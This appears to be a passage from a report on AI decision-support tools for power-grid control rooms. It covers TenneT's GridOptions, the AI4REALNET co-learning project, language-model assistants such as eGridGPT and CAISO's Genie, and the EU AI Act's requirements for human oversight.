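3. **The AI recomputes.** It keeps North as the operator set it, searches the other substations and recommends splitting East.
4. **The operator targets what congestion remains.** North and East together are enough for the expected forecast, but not if the wind is stronger. The operator fixes both and asks for a third action to cover that case.
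5. **The AI recomputes again.** It suggests South and shows the results for both forecasts.
6. **The operator adopts the plan in stages.** Operators will split North and East before 16:00 and keep South in reserve.
7. **The AI monitors the plan.** It repeats the calculation whenever a new forecast arrives, and alerts the operator if the plan is no longer good enough.

| Substations split | Highest load, expected wind | Highest load, strong wind |
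|---|---|---|
| None | 118% | 129% |
| North | 106% | 116% |
| North and East | 97% | 106% |
| North, East and South | 93% | 98% |

The operator understands what each action contributes because they added the actions one at a time. Someone who received the three-substation plan ready-made would not know that South matters only in strong wind. They might split South unnecessarily, or not realize they could leave it out of the plan if the wind dropped.

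Monitoring the plan against new forecasts can reveal a problem hours before it happens, but an alert helps only if it arrives before the deadline for deciding on South. The published pattern specifies an alert when the plan's limits are exceeded, but not how much warning the operator should get.

Building a plan in stages also makes the search much smaller. With 31 alternatives at each of the nine substations, as in the earlier example, there are 84 × 31³, or about 2.5 million, ways to rearrange three of them. Choosing one substation at a time takes 9 × 31 + 8 × 31 + 7 × 31 = 744 checks.

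However, the best group of three substations might not include North, and an operator who fixed North in the first step would never see that group. This is less likely in the published pattern, where the operator looks at complete plans before picking the first substation. But that choice can still anchor the operator, and each later search builds on it.

### What operators have and what is on paper

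Koster and colleagues also sketched a screen for all three patterns. A timeline at the top shows forecast congestion up to 48 hours ahead. The area below it lists the operator's saved plans and each search they requested, so they can return to an earlier version. The paper reports no test of this screen with operators and leaves open how they would manage several rounds of planning alongside their other work on a shift.

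| Feature | GridOptions in use | Design of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing several plans | Yes | Yes |
| New plans for each day | Fixed shortlist in the first version | Yes |
| Fixing part of a plan and recomputing | No | Yes |
| Testing plans against several forecasts | No | Yes |
| Monitoring an adopted plan | No | Yes |
| Learning from operators' choices | Only through the developers | No step for it |

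The design will be practical only if it is fast enough. Operators can wait an hour for a list of plans in the evening, but not for each round of a conversation. Groeneveld and colleagues' exact method takes less than three minutes to plan a whole day, but only after the computer has calculated the flows for every arrangement, which takes far longer. They suggest training a program to imitate the method's results so that it can answer in near real time. The operator would then work with a learned agent, whose suggestions are harder to trace than the present tool's.

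### Is a constraint a message?

The design has most of the elements of two-way communication. The AI starts the exchange by reporting congestion, and the operator corrects and refines its plans. They do this without conversing in ordinary language, which helps in a control room because instructions in ordinary language might be ambiguous. "Keep North split" has only one meaning for the software.

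The design gives the AI no way to flag a questionable choice by the operator. Once the operator fixes North, the AI searches within that limit even if the limit is a mistake. The best plan within the limit can never be better than the best plan without it, so the software could search for both and report the difference, without needing the operator's reasons. If the best plan with North fixed leaves a load of 93% and the best plan overall leaves 88%, fixing North adds five percentage points to the load. The operator could then change the choice, or keep it for a reason that is not in the software's data.

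The constraint also leaves out the operator's reason, as did CAB's records of operators' choices. An operator who excludes East because a crew leaves at 15:00 enters the same constraint as one who has never liked splitting it, so the software has no sound basis for learning from the exclusion.

Researchers at Elia Group and TenneT have used a slower way to collect operators' reasons for rejecting a proposal. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) presented proposed grid arrangements to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into rules for optimisers, such as keeping voltages within safe limits and coordinating with neighbouring grids. People learn from the answers and improve the software themselves, as TenneT's developers do when they revise the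 GridOptions shortlist with operators.

In his thesis, Koster also wants the interface to record how operators challenge and adjust the AI's output, so that its recommendations improve. None of the three patterns includes such a step, and a constraint affects only later searches in the same plan. The operator, however, can learn a good deal by changing one substation at a time and watching the load.

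Retraining GridOptions on operators' choices, as CAB planned, would also have to preserve the variety of plans that makes it useful. If operators usually fix North, the program might stop proposing plans without it, and plan C would be missing on a day when a crew was working at North.

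## AI4REALNET: operators and agents that learn from each other

TenneT's new design for GridOptions lets operators correct a plan, but the software does not learn from their corrections. Researchers in AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic, want operators and AI to improve by working together. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027, with a budget of about €4 million. Bessa coordinates it from INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute. RTE, TenneT and the German and Swiss railways take part.

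The three fields use different equipment but pose similar decision problems. A railway supervisor reroutes trains after a breakdown, an air traffic supervisor splits or merges sectors of airspace as traffic and staffing change, and a grid operator relieves congestion. Mussi and colleagues found that all three choose among a very large number of actions, with uncertain forecasts and little time. Their decisions also affect colleagues who control neighbouring areas.

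### Three ways to share control

Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three modes, according to who decides and who acts.

| | Human control with AI help | Joint decision-making | AI control under human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The operator | Either | The AI, within the operator's directions |
| Who acts | The operator | Either | The AI |
| What the AI gives the operator | Important information and possible actions | What it is doing, and proposals | Results, and a warning if it cannot continue |
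| What the operator gives the AI | Requests, if the tool accepts any | What they are doing, and responses to proposals | Goals, limits and priorities |

For example, the forecast at 14:00 might show the flow on the three lines from the coast to the city passing 1,000 MW at 18:00. In the first mode, the AI points out the problem and lists possible remedies, and the operator chooses one and gives the command. GridOptions works this way. In the second mode, joint decision-making, the operator might phone the power plant while the agent looks for a switching action. Each needs information about what the other is doing, or the TSO could pay for redispatch that the agent's switching has made unnecessary. In the third mode, the operator tells the agent to keep the lines within the N-1 rule as cheaply as possible, and the agent chooses and carries out the actions.

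Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect the right mode to depend on the situation. They also suggest limiting the AI's freedom to act in the second mode so that it and the operator can learn from each other. The AI would propose an action, and the operator would accept, reject or change it before it was carried out.

The third mode relies on simple functions that operators can use without knowing how they work, such as one that relieves a particular line. Ideally, operators combine these functions and never have to intervene in them. If something fails, control has to fall back to a less automated mode in which the operator can adjust every detail. Bainbridge's warning applies because the operator would take over the hardest cases with the least recent practice.

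### The operator as director

Mussi and colleagues share this concern. They propose that the operator should be a "director" who instructs one or more agents, rather than passively monitoring the AI. The agents then divide the work, either under a lead agent or as equals. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, the project has developed systems in which several agents negotiate under human supervision.

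In an invented example, the director asks for 200 MW of relief on the three lines by 18:00 and allows up to €5,000 an hour for redispatch. One agent proposes switching that would move 120 MW to a neighbouring area. That area's agent can accept only 80 MW because of maintenance, so the other 120 MW of relief must come from redispatch. At €50 per megawatt-hour, that costs €6,000 an hour, above the limit. The agents report this to the director. Without having to search through switching actions, the director can then decide whether to raise the limit or ask the maintenance crew to finish early.

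The idea has some support in the psychology of work. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*, cite research that people are motivated when they find their work meaningful, feel responsible for the outcome and learn how it turned out. They compare a worker without feedback to a long jumper who never hears how far they jumped. Someone who sets the goals and limits has more influence over the outcome than someone who approves a finished recommendation.

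It is less clear that directing agents keeps operators ready to take over. An operator who gives six directions in a shift may spend the time between them monitoring the agents, the role the proposal was meant to replace. Setting goals also gives operators little practice in switching grid equipment, which they would have to do if the agents failed. Mussi and colleagues base their case for the director role on earlier automation research and have not compared directors with ordinary supervisors.

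### What the operator should learn

Co-learning is meant to protect operators' skills as well as improve the AI. People use mental models, or internal pictures of how something works, to predict what it will do. Mussi and colleagues want operators to keep improving four of them:

- **The grid:** for example, which lines fill up first when the wind rises on the coast.
- **The AI:** what it does well and where it tends to fail.
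- **Colleagues:** how a decision in one area affects the people who control the next.
- **Oneself:** one's own habits and biases, such as taking more risks at the end of a shift.

The last is especially hard to learn alone, because people recognise biases in others more easily than in themselves.

An AI that only recommends actions does little to improve any of these models. *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments* (Hamouche, Dettling et al., 2026) compares it to a maths teacher who tells students the answers. The paper describes four other ways an AI can help. The AI can explain a situation, let operators explore it in a simulation, prompt them to reflect ("animation"), or show them patterns in their own behaviour ("mirroring").

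They fit these into a cycle from the psychologist David Kolb, in which people have an experience, reflect on it, form a general idea and test it. Suppose an operator tends to underestimate the flow from the coast on windy evenings. The numbers are invented, but the functions are among those Hamouche and colleagues propose.

1. **Experience.** At 14:00, the AI shows how the evening might develop under different winds. The operator expects a peak of 1,050 MW.
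2. **Reflection.** The flow reaches 1,150 MW. The AI asks which signs led the operator to expect less, and shows that their estimates for the last 20 windy evenings were 80 MW too low on average.
3. **General idea.** The AI drafts a rule from similar evenings. If the wind is rising by 14:00, add 80 MW, unless a wind farm is out of service. The operator edits the rule.
4. **Experiment.** The operator tries the rule on past evenings in a simulator, where a mistake does no harm.

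The operator comes to understand the grid and their own habits better, and can use that knowledge when the AI is switched off. A recommendation to redispatch 150 MW would have solved that evening's problem, but the operator would have learned much less from it.

The position paper gives reasons to prefer exploration to explanation. In several studies it cites, explanations did not automatically lead to better decisions. Operators also usually cannot check an explanation and have to take it on trust, but they can test an AI's limits by trying it on cases they know. The paper also recommends "cognitive forcing", in which the person makes a first decision before seeing the AI's response. This should help with anchoring, which the paper says nobody has found a way to eliminate when an AI gives recommendations.

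An operator with 15 minutes to relieve a line cannot answer questions about their reasoning, so most of the learning would have to happen in quiet hours or after the shift. Some functions are also intrusive. Hamouche and colleagues suggest heat maps of where operators looked and comparisons with other operators, and AI4REALNET has released software that estimates a person's stress and cognitive performance from physiological data. Operators might welcome such records for their own training but object if managers used them in appraisals.

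Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest more modest additions to GridOptions. Besides letting operators test their own plans, the tool could alert them when it recommends an action they have never seen, and ask whether the action fits what they know about the grid.

### What the agent can learn

The AI can learn from what operators do, from how they change its proposals, or from which of several plans they prefer.

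**Imitation learning** usually treats the operator's action as the only right answer, but several actions may work equally well on a grid. "Soft labels" spread the credit over several good actions, for example 50% to splitting North, 40% to splitting East and 10% to the rest. CORDIS reports that an agent trained on soft labels for grid problems did better than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, but its labels came from simulated results, not from operators.

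**Corrections** help with a weakness of imitation. After a small mistake, an agent can end up in a situation that the operators' records don't cover and then make a larger mistake. If operators correct the agent while it works, their corrections cover the situations it gets into. A correction also carries more information than a rejection. With 310 switching actions to choose from, a rejection rules out only one, while a correction identifies the one the operator wants.

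**Inverse reinforcement learning** is a method for inferring the goals behind operators' actions. In the earlier GridOptions example, plan A scored 84 + 5w and plan B scored 93 + w, where each round of switching counts as w points of load and the lower score is better. If an operator picks B, their w must be above 2.25, but this choice sets no upper limit. Suppose the same operator later chooses a plan with a load of 90% and two rounds of switching over plan B. That plan scores 90 + 2w, so w must also be below 3, which places it between 2.25 and 3.

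Real operators are less consistent than this, so **learning from preferences** uses probabilities. Mussi and colleagues refer to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short clips. The usual formula for such choices is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(V_A − V_B)),

where P(B) is the probability that the operator picks plan B over plan A, V_A and V_B are the values the agent has learned for the plans, and e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the values matters. If they are equal, the formula gives 50%.

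Suppose a plan's value is the negative of its score, and the agent sets w at 2.5. Plan A is then worth −96.5 and plan B −95.5. Because B is worth 1 more, the agent predicts that operators will pick it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If they actually pick it 90% of the time, the difference should be about 2.2, and training raises w to 2.8. In practice, the agent would adjust many such weights at once, using many pairs of plans.

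The formula attributes every choice to the values of the plans, so the estimate of w can be wrong when operators have other reasons. Suppose the correct w is 2.5, but on half of all days a maintenance crew at the East substation rules out plan A. Operators then pick B on all of those days and on 73% of the others, or about 87% overall. An agent that has no data about the crew will set w at 2.7, which overstates how much operators dislike switching. If operators noted the reason, as operators did in StoryLines, the developers could leave those days out.

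### Bad habits and rare emergencies

An agent that predicted operators' choices perfectly would also repeat their mistakes, such as their neglect of switching. It would learn a high value of w, and its recommendations would seem to confirm the habit, so co-learning could make both the operators and the agent more confident without improving their decisions.

One reply from researchers is to train the agent on simulated results, as in the soft-label work, so that an action earns credit for relieving the grid even if operators rarely use it. This works well for anything the simulator includes, such as the load on lines. It doesn't help when only the operators know that a circuit breaker is unreliable, which is the kind of knowledge co-learning was supposed to capture.

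The position paper also describes "shielding", in which fixed rules block dangerous actions whatever the agent has learned. These rules can stop an agent from copying a dangerous habit, but not one that is safe but expensive. An agent could also learn from people with different levels of skill. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation* lists a theoretical paper by Poiani and colleagues, *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They show that watching less skilled experts alongside the best one can narrow down the goals that explain the best one's behaviour. A TSO would first need to know who its best operators are, which is difficult when they work on different days and face different problems.

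Emergencies cause a different problem because they provide little feedback. Suppose operators make ten routine choices a day and face four serious emergencies a year. After a year, the agent can use 3,650 routine choices to estimate a preference of 73% to within about 1.5 percentage points. With only four emergency choices, the margin is about 44 points, so the agent has learned almost nothing about what operators want in emergencies.

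Simulators can provide more cases. According to CORDIS, the project has built programs that disturb the simulated systems with cyberattacks and equipment failures. The agent can practise on thousands of these disturbances without operators, but it still needs operators' time to learn what they prefer. If ten operators each worked through 12 simulated emergencies a year, the agent would have 120 choices to learn from and the margin would fall to about 8 points. The operators would also get useful practice, although they might choose differently in a real emergency.

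### When the agent changes

An operator's mental model of the AI goes out of date whenever the AI changes, even for the better. Suppose an agent gives good advice in 900 of 1,000 test cases, and in 940 after retraining. The 60 remaining failures might include 25 cases that the old version handled well. An operator who had learned to trust the agent in those cases would now be wrong to do so, and couldn't tell this from the higher average.

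In the position paper, Mussi and colleagues expect operators to keep updating their picture of the AI and adjusting their trust as they discover where it makes mistakes. They draw on work by van den Bosch and colleagues, who argue that a co-learning agent needs six models of its own, covering the shared vocabulary, the team, the task, the agent itself, its human partner and how to communicate. The agent's model of itself should let it report what it can and cannot do.

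That is a reasonable goal, but a retrained agent may describe its own abilities wrongly. A simpler check would be to run the old and new versions on the same past cases and show operators where the advice differs. In the example, operators could review the 25 new failures in an afternoon, but they would have to repeat the review every morning if the agent retrained every night.

Frequent retraining also makes safety testing difficult, because results for one version may not hold for the next. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want continuous monitoring of the AI's behaviour and an officer who checks that decisions comply with the rules. Mussi and colleagues add stress tests and a way to return to manual control. These measures can catch a bad version, but each new version still needs to be tested.

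The practical solution is probably to collect feedback continuously and update the agent in steps. If testing takes four weeks, operators work with an agent that is at least four weeks behind their latest corrections. TenneT's developers already work at about this pace when they revise the GridOptions shortlist with operators. Slower updates also give operators time to learn how the current version behaves, so they may be better for co-learning than daily updates.

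### AINETUS, the open-source release

The project's main software for power grids is AINETUS. Jones (2026), in *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, reported on 1 June that it was available to users worldwide through LF Energy, which also hosts OperatorFabric. Anyone can use and modify the code. Bessa's slides from February describe these parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Learned agents | Look for grid actions, using several methods, one of which is called co-learning |
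| Alarm functions | Predict when an agent will fail, estimate uncertainty and provide explanations |
| Graph neural solver | Estimates the flows on lines |
| Grid2Op | Simulates the grid |
| InteractiveAI | Shows operators the grid, events and suggested actions |

Some of the agents divide a large grid into smaller problems by grouping actions with the parts of the grid they affect most. Splitting the ten substations in the earlier example into two groups of five cuts the number of joint arrangements from about a million billion to about 67 million. The smaller problems are easier to learn, and Mussi and colleagues argue that each local decision will also be easier for people to understand. But the division works only if switching in one group has little effect on the other, and an explanation of a local decision may leave out that effect.

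The solver is a neural network that predicts the flow on each line from the power entering and leaving the grid at each substation. Its training penalises predictions that break the laws of physics, such as more power arriving at a substation than leaving it, so it can learn without a large set of solved examples. Fast estimates would help with two-way planning like TenneT's, where the operator waits for new results in every round.

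Jones describes two uses on the grid. In the first, the assistant finds congestion and helps operators manage it. In the second, the assistant moves from simulation to a real grid, where the data may have gaps. It has to cope with real conditions and alert the operator when the data is not good enough for it to work alone. This alert goes beyond the L2RPN warnings, which came from agents that always had complete data about the simulated grid.

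LF Energy lists AINETUS as a "sandbox" project, an early stage of development. Current work covers switching and redispatch, and the developers plan to add voltage control and smarter alarm handling. Bessa's schedule listed further releases for September 2026 and March 2027. The release makes it easier for other TSOs to test these ideas, but including a co-learning agent is not evidence that operators have taught it anything or learned anything from it.

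### What the project has tested with operators

The most substantial study with grid operators on the project's list of papers is Viebahn and colleagues' usability test of GridOptions with eight senior operators. The tool did not learn from the operators between the two rounds of testing. Koster and colleagues held control-room sessions for their two-way design but did not measure performance in them.

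Three other results concern the AI alone, with a program as the expert or judge. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024), which is on the same list, describes a neural network trained to copy rule-based programs. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) presents an agent for the project's L2RPN benchmark. For railways, Bessa describes a fast planner that learns to imitate the best routes, which a slower planner finds.

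For air traffic, the researchers developed a method that lets a supervisor steer the search for a good way to divide the airspace. CORDIS reports that the method gives people more transparency and control, but includes no figures from supervisors who used it.

The project has a detailed evaluation plan. According to CORDIS, it includes 62 measures and 12 scenarios, covering the AI's reliability as well as trust, workload, co-learning and long-term effects on people. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns. The report for the year to September 2025 gives no results from operators, and none of the titles on CORDIS's list from May 2026 mentions a co-learning trial. In a paper published in April 2026, Hamouche and colleagues wrote that studies of their learning functions were still to come.

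The project has therefore published no figures on whether operators and an agent both improve over months of working together. In 2024, the position paper reported that most research on co-learning was theoretical or used agents that did not learn. In some experiments, a hidden person played the part of the AI. Such experiments can show how people react to a helpful partner, but not how they cope with one that changes through retraining.

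To measure learning on both sides, researchers would have to test the operators and the agent separately as well as together. Suppose that over six months, the share of simulated problems they solve together rises from 80% to 90%, while the agent's share alone rises from 70% to 88% and the operators' share alone falls from 75% to 65%. Researchers who looked only at the joint result could conclude that both sides had learned, when the operators had lost skill. Adding a second group that works with an agent that never changes would help separate the effect of the agent's learning from that of practice with the tool.

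## Language-model assistants in North American control rooms

GridOptions and InteractiveAI mostly give operators tables, event cards and buttons. Several North American projects let operators type questions in ordinary language instead. These projects use large language models like the one behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

Much of what operators work with is text. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) notes that the North American reliability standards alone ran to 1,926 pages, and operators must also follow regional and company procedures. Alarms are short messages, and *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki) describes floods of 1,000 an hour. The agents in the L2RPN competitions could not use any of this text, because they worked only with numbers from a simulator.

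### eGridGPT and its alarm tool

eGridGPT comes from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). The operator asks a question about the state of the grid, and the software combines it with live measurements and the latest security checks. The language model drafts possible actions. A digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the grid, then tests them, and the software keeps the most promising. The operator can add a complication, such as a failed communication link, and have the options tested again. A last filter removes anything that could cause a major outage, and the operator chooses from what remains. eGridGPT cannot carry out an action itself.

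These filters should spare operators from reading suggestions that would never work. But they also hide the rejected options, so an error in the digital twin could remove a good remedy without the operator knowing it existed.

The laboratory already has a simulator to build on. NREL's *Control Room of the Future* describes one that mimics operations across the whole western grid. For security, the language models run on a utility's own computers. Developers train them first on general power engineering, then on standards and procedures, and finally on the utility's own records.

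Choi and colleagues planned to test eGridGPT on the certification exam that human operators take, but they report no score and no trial with operators. Their one result is on a clerical task, matching equipment names that often differ between the real-time and planning models of the grid. This takes staff weeks, and the language model did it in minutes, though the researchers do not report what share of the names it matched correctly. They then simulated one event with both the converted grid model and the real-time one, and the results were very similar. This is a good use of a language model, but it provides little evidence about how well the model would advise operators.

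The newer part of the project is SEA-IT, an alarm tool. In Kroposki's sample exchange, the operator asks it to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool reports that many substations have stopped sending measurements and asks whether to restart the link. Next it reports overloaded lines and offers to rerun the power flow, then reports falling frequency and offers to redispatch. The operator answers each question with yes or no.

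Asking before every step keeps the operator involved, but the questions differ greatly in importance. Rerunning a calculation doesn't affect the grid, but redispatch does. Kroposki does not specify whether a "yes" would send the command or only prepare it. The missing measurements might also explain the apparent overloads. If so, the operator should settle the first question before considering the third, but may not stop to do that after typing "yes" twice.

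*AVEVA PI System + AI* (Choi, 2025) labelled eGridGPT a proof of concept. By June 2026, according to *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), SEA-IT had a dashboard and a model running on local computers. The same slides list accuracy, extreme events and a shortage of training data as remaining hurdles. The laboratory has published no accuracy figures for SEA-IT.

### Maintenance requests in California

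The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) does the work of a TSO in California and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Companies that want to take a line or power plant out of service send CAISO a request, and its staff check each one for errors and for its effect on the grid. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, puts the workload at more than 700 new requests a day and about 40 hours of staff time. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, the company that built CAISO's assistant, Genie.

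Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe the pilot from CAISO's side in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. Staff can ask Genie, for example, which maintenance requests could limit the link between California and Oregon (Path 66) the next day. Before answering, the software retrieves past requests, operating procedures and public price data, and it cites what it used. It can also point out anomalies in a request and recommend next steps, but the operators make the decisions.

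Genie divides the work among several agents. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, one scans requests' free-form notes for important terms, using CAISO's own dictionary. Another looks for similar past outages, and others write nightly summaries. In July 2025, operators were testing four agents one at a time to find errors before OATI combined the agents.

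Staff can use the citations to check an answer against its source. This works well for questions about procedures, but determining whether tomorrow's grid will stay within its limits still requires a simulation, which CAISO's engineers already run as part of their reviews.

Khuhro writes that Genie is now live in production, and attributes the results to a presentation by CAISO's Gopinathan at a 2026 engineering conference. CAISO's own *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026) mentions only that CAISO is "testing a new AI tool" to monitor the next day's capacity, and does not name Genie. The claim of full production use therefore comes from the vendor.

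Khuhro reports that Genie analyses more than 500 requests each night in under eight minutes, or about one second each. This is computing time, so comparing it with the 40 hours of staff time would greatly exaggerate the saving. CAISO chose review time as its first measure of success and was still establishing a baseline in July 2025. Khuhro gives no figures for staff hours saved or accuracy.

The most important missing figure is how many bad requests Genie fails to flag. Suppose 10 of 700 requests contain a serious error and Genie flags nine of them. If staff read only the flagged requests, they save most of their time but miss the tenth error. If they still check all 700, they will probably catch it but save much less time. When asked about missed events, the conference panel answered in part that people provide a second line of defence, but this is true only if staff still look at requests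 that Genie did not flag.

### Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has worked on language tools for the grid for several years. PNNL (2024) presented ChatGrid, which lets operators ask questions about the grid and get easy-to-interpret answers. In *Connecting Minds*, Chen and Anderson (2025) then proposed twenty uses of language models, five of them in grid operations.

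In July 2026, PNNL (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to test AI tools for emergencies. The tools might help operators decide where to shut off power during a wildfire, or how to keep it flowing in a hurricane. They are meant to sort and condense information, while a person makes the decision. The tests will take place in PNNL's operations centre, which PNNL describes as a simulated control room. PNNL has not yet published the questions operators will be able to ask, the exact data the models will receive, or any results.

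The partners plan to reduce invented facts with neuro-symbolic AI, which combines a learned model with explicit knowledge and reasoning, in this case about the physics of the grid. According to Khuhro's account of the conference panel, PNNL researcher Alex Anderson warned that language models invent categories of data and sometimes write a query in the wrong language. PNNL's general approach to these problems is to organise the data with the Common Information Model, a standard vocabulary for power systems, so the system still relies on formal terms beneath the ordinary language. The AI also calls conventional power-flow software, which it can use to test a recommended action against possible failures.

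Amazon has a similar plan for control rooms in general. In *From Generative to Agentic*, Wang (2026) outlines a "co-operator" that draws on thousands of simulations and presents risks, consequences and options, while a person remains in charge.

Reliance on cloud computing may be an obstacle. According to Kroposki's slides, security rules currently allow no cloud services in this setting. PNNL will test on a mixture of local and cloud computing, and Khuhro reports that it has pointed to ways of building cloud applications that comply with the rules. If utilities still insist on local computers, they may have to install a smaller model than the one PNNL tests, and the test results might not apply to it.

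### One request, from sentence to reply

A safe design limits the language model to interpreting the question and describing the answer. Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) built such a prototype, *GridMind*, at Argonne National Laboratory. The model turns the request into a structured command, conventional software does the calculation, and a further check looks for failed or impossible results. Every number in the reply comes from the stored output. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate system, interprets plain-language requests about new power plants, extracting the location, capacity and type.

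Jin and colleagues report that all the language models they tested had a 100% success rate on a standard 118-node network. This is strong evidence that a language model can operate a solver, but operators' requests will not always be as clear as "Solve IEEE 118".

In an invented example, three lines run from the coast to the city, each rated at 500 MW, and the forecast flow at 18:00 is 1,200 MW. An operator types, "If we drop the coast flow 700, can line 2 come out at 18:00?" The operator means a drop *to* 700 MW, but the language model interprets it as a drop *by* 700 MW.

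The model therefore runs the simulator with line 2 removed and the total flow set to 500 MW. The two remaining lines carry 250 MW each. If one fails, the other carries 500 MW, exactly its rating, so the assistant replies that line 2 can be disconnected. The operator reduces the flow to 700 MW and disconnects the line. The remaining lines now carry 350 MW each, and if one fails, the other will carry 700 MW, or 140% of its rating.

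The digital twin cannot catch this mistake, because it correctly simulated the request it received. The operator could catch it if the screen showed the translated request ("Line 2 out, flow reduced from 1,200 to 500 MW") before the simulation ran. The reply should also repeat the condition, as in "Yes, if the flow is no more than 500 MW", because a plain "yes" doesn't give the operator another chance to notice the mistake.

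Other mistakes need other checks:

| Possible mistake | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|
| The model picks a different line with a similar name | The screen highlights the line on a map before the simulation |
| The model invents a line that does not exist | The software rejects any name that is not in the grid database |
| The simulation leaves out the N-1 rule, so 700 MW looks safe at 70% of each line's rating | The software always tests the loss of each line, whatever the request |
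| The grid data is old or lacks a maintenance outage | The reply shows the time of the data and the outages it includes |
| The calculation fails to reach a valid solution | The software checks the solver's status and the balance of power |
| The model writes 104% instead of 140% | The software inserts the number from the solver's output |

Once the operator corrects the request, the assistant should reply that line 2 cannot be taken out of service at 700 MW, because losing another line would load the only remaining line to 140%. It should also give the limit of 500 MW.

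Confusing "to" and "by" is a realistic mistake. Choi's 2025 slides include a sample question about how far the flow on a "Path YY" could rise. The sample answer is that it "can increase to 1,224 MW from 2,453 MW", with a rating of 3,675 MW. This presumably means *by* 1,224 MW, since an increase cannot end at a lower number. The difference between the rating and the flow is 1,222 MW, but the extra 2 MW hardly matters and may come from rounding. The wording matters more, because an operator in a hurry could misread it badly. Having the software insert the numbers into fixed wording would avoid the problem.

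### What operators gain and lose by typing

Operators can use ordinary language to ask questions that the designers did not foresee, and they can follow up without learning a new menu. This also makes it easier for new staff to get started. Khuhro reports that looking up a procedure at CAISO now takes seconds instead of minutes.

Operators can also use language to give reasons, which GridOptions' constraints leave out. An operator could type that the East substation is unavailable because a crew is there until 15:00, and the assistant could make it available again after that. The assistant would have to turn that sentence into a constraint with an end time, so the operator should see and confirm the constraint.

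This flexibility makes ambiguity possible. Khuhro gives the example of "COI", which means the California-Oregon Intertie to a grid operator but which a general chatbot might read as a certificate of insurance. Training on local vocabulary solves that case, but when two readings both make sense on the grid, as with the 700 MW, the assistant has to ask which is meant or show its interpretation.

Invented facts, or hallucinations, are easier to control, at least for numbers and equipment names. The Electric Power Research Institute's (EPRI) alarm tool, aLLarMa, keeps grid data separate from the language model. EPRI (2026) describes the tool's safeguards as eliminating hallucinations, but that is probably too strong because the language model still interprets the question and explains the results. It could retrieve the wrong alarms or describe the right ones badly.

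Operators may not have time to read a long answer in an emergency. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds, which would leave 45 seconds for the operator who had two minutes to decide whether to start a power plant. A task card with the deadline and the expected load would be much quicker to read. aLLarMa has an expert mode with shorter explanations, which should help. Language models can also save reading time by summarizing 1,000 alarms, but operators then depend on the summary to include the alarm that matters.

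A language model's explanation can also sound convincing without describing how the model reached its answer, because the model writes both by predicting text. Choi and colleagues list explanations of how the AI developed its suggestions among the topics that still need research, and none of the three projects has published a test of whether its explanations accurately describe how the model reached its answers. Operators would do better to check the record of what the software simulated and found, but experiments on over-reliance are needed to learn whether they would check it.

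Operators most need assistance in emergencies, according to Kroposki, but that is when typing and reading are least practical. Genie, the tool closest to routine use, mainly supports planned maintenance, where staff usually have time to question an answer and open its sources.

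## The European legal duty of human oversight, and whether people can fulfil it

The designers of almost every tool described so far chose to leave the decision to a person. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed that duty and changed the test for which systems it covers. The Act relies on people noticing when an AI system is wrong. Psychologists have tested that ability many times, but seldom with grid operators.

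### What Article 14 requires

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. The grid examples are invented.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example on the grid |
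|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that an agent never trained on voltage problems |
| Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems | Recall a training session that included bad advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | See that a load of 97% assumes one particular wind forecast |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Pay for redispatch instead of accepting a switching action |
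| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop an agent without leaving a substation half switched |

The Act does not generally require a person to approve every action. It requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere, oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the company that uses it.

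The clause on over-reliance requires only that people be able to remain aware of the tendency. An operator can know about over-reliance and still accept a bad plan on a night shift. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this clause in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* and argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects other causes of automation bias, such as the circumstances in which people use a system.

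A TSO that uses a high-risk system is its "deployer". The Act uses "operator" for any company in the supply chain, so the person in the control room is not legally an operator. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell workers before introducing the system. Authority could matter a good deal in practice, because a control room operator who rejects a free switching action and spends €10,000 an hour on redispatch needs to know that the company will accept the decision, even if no line fails.

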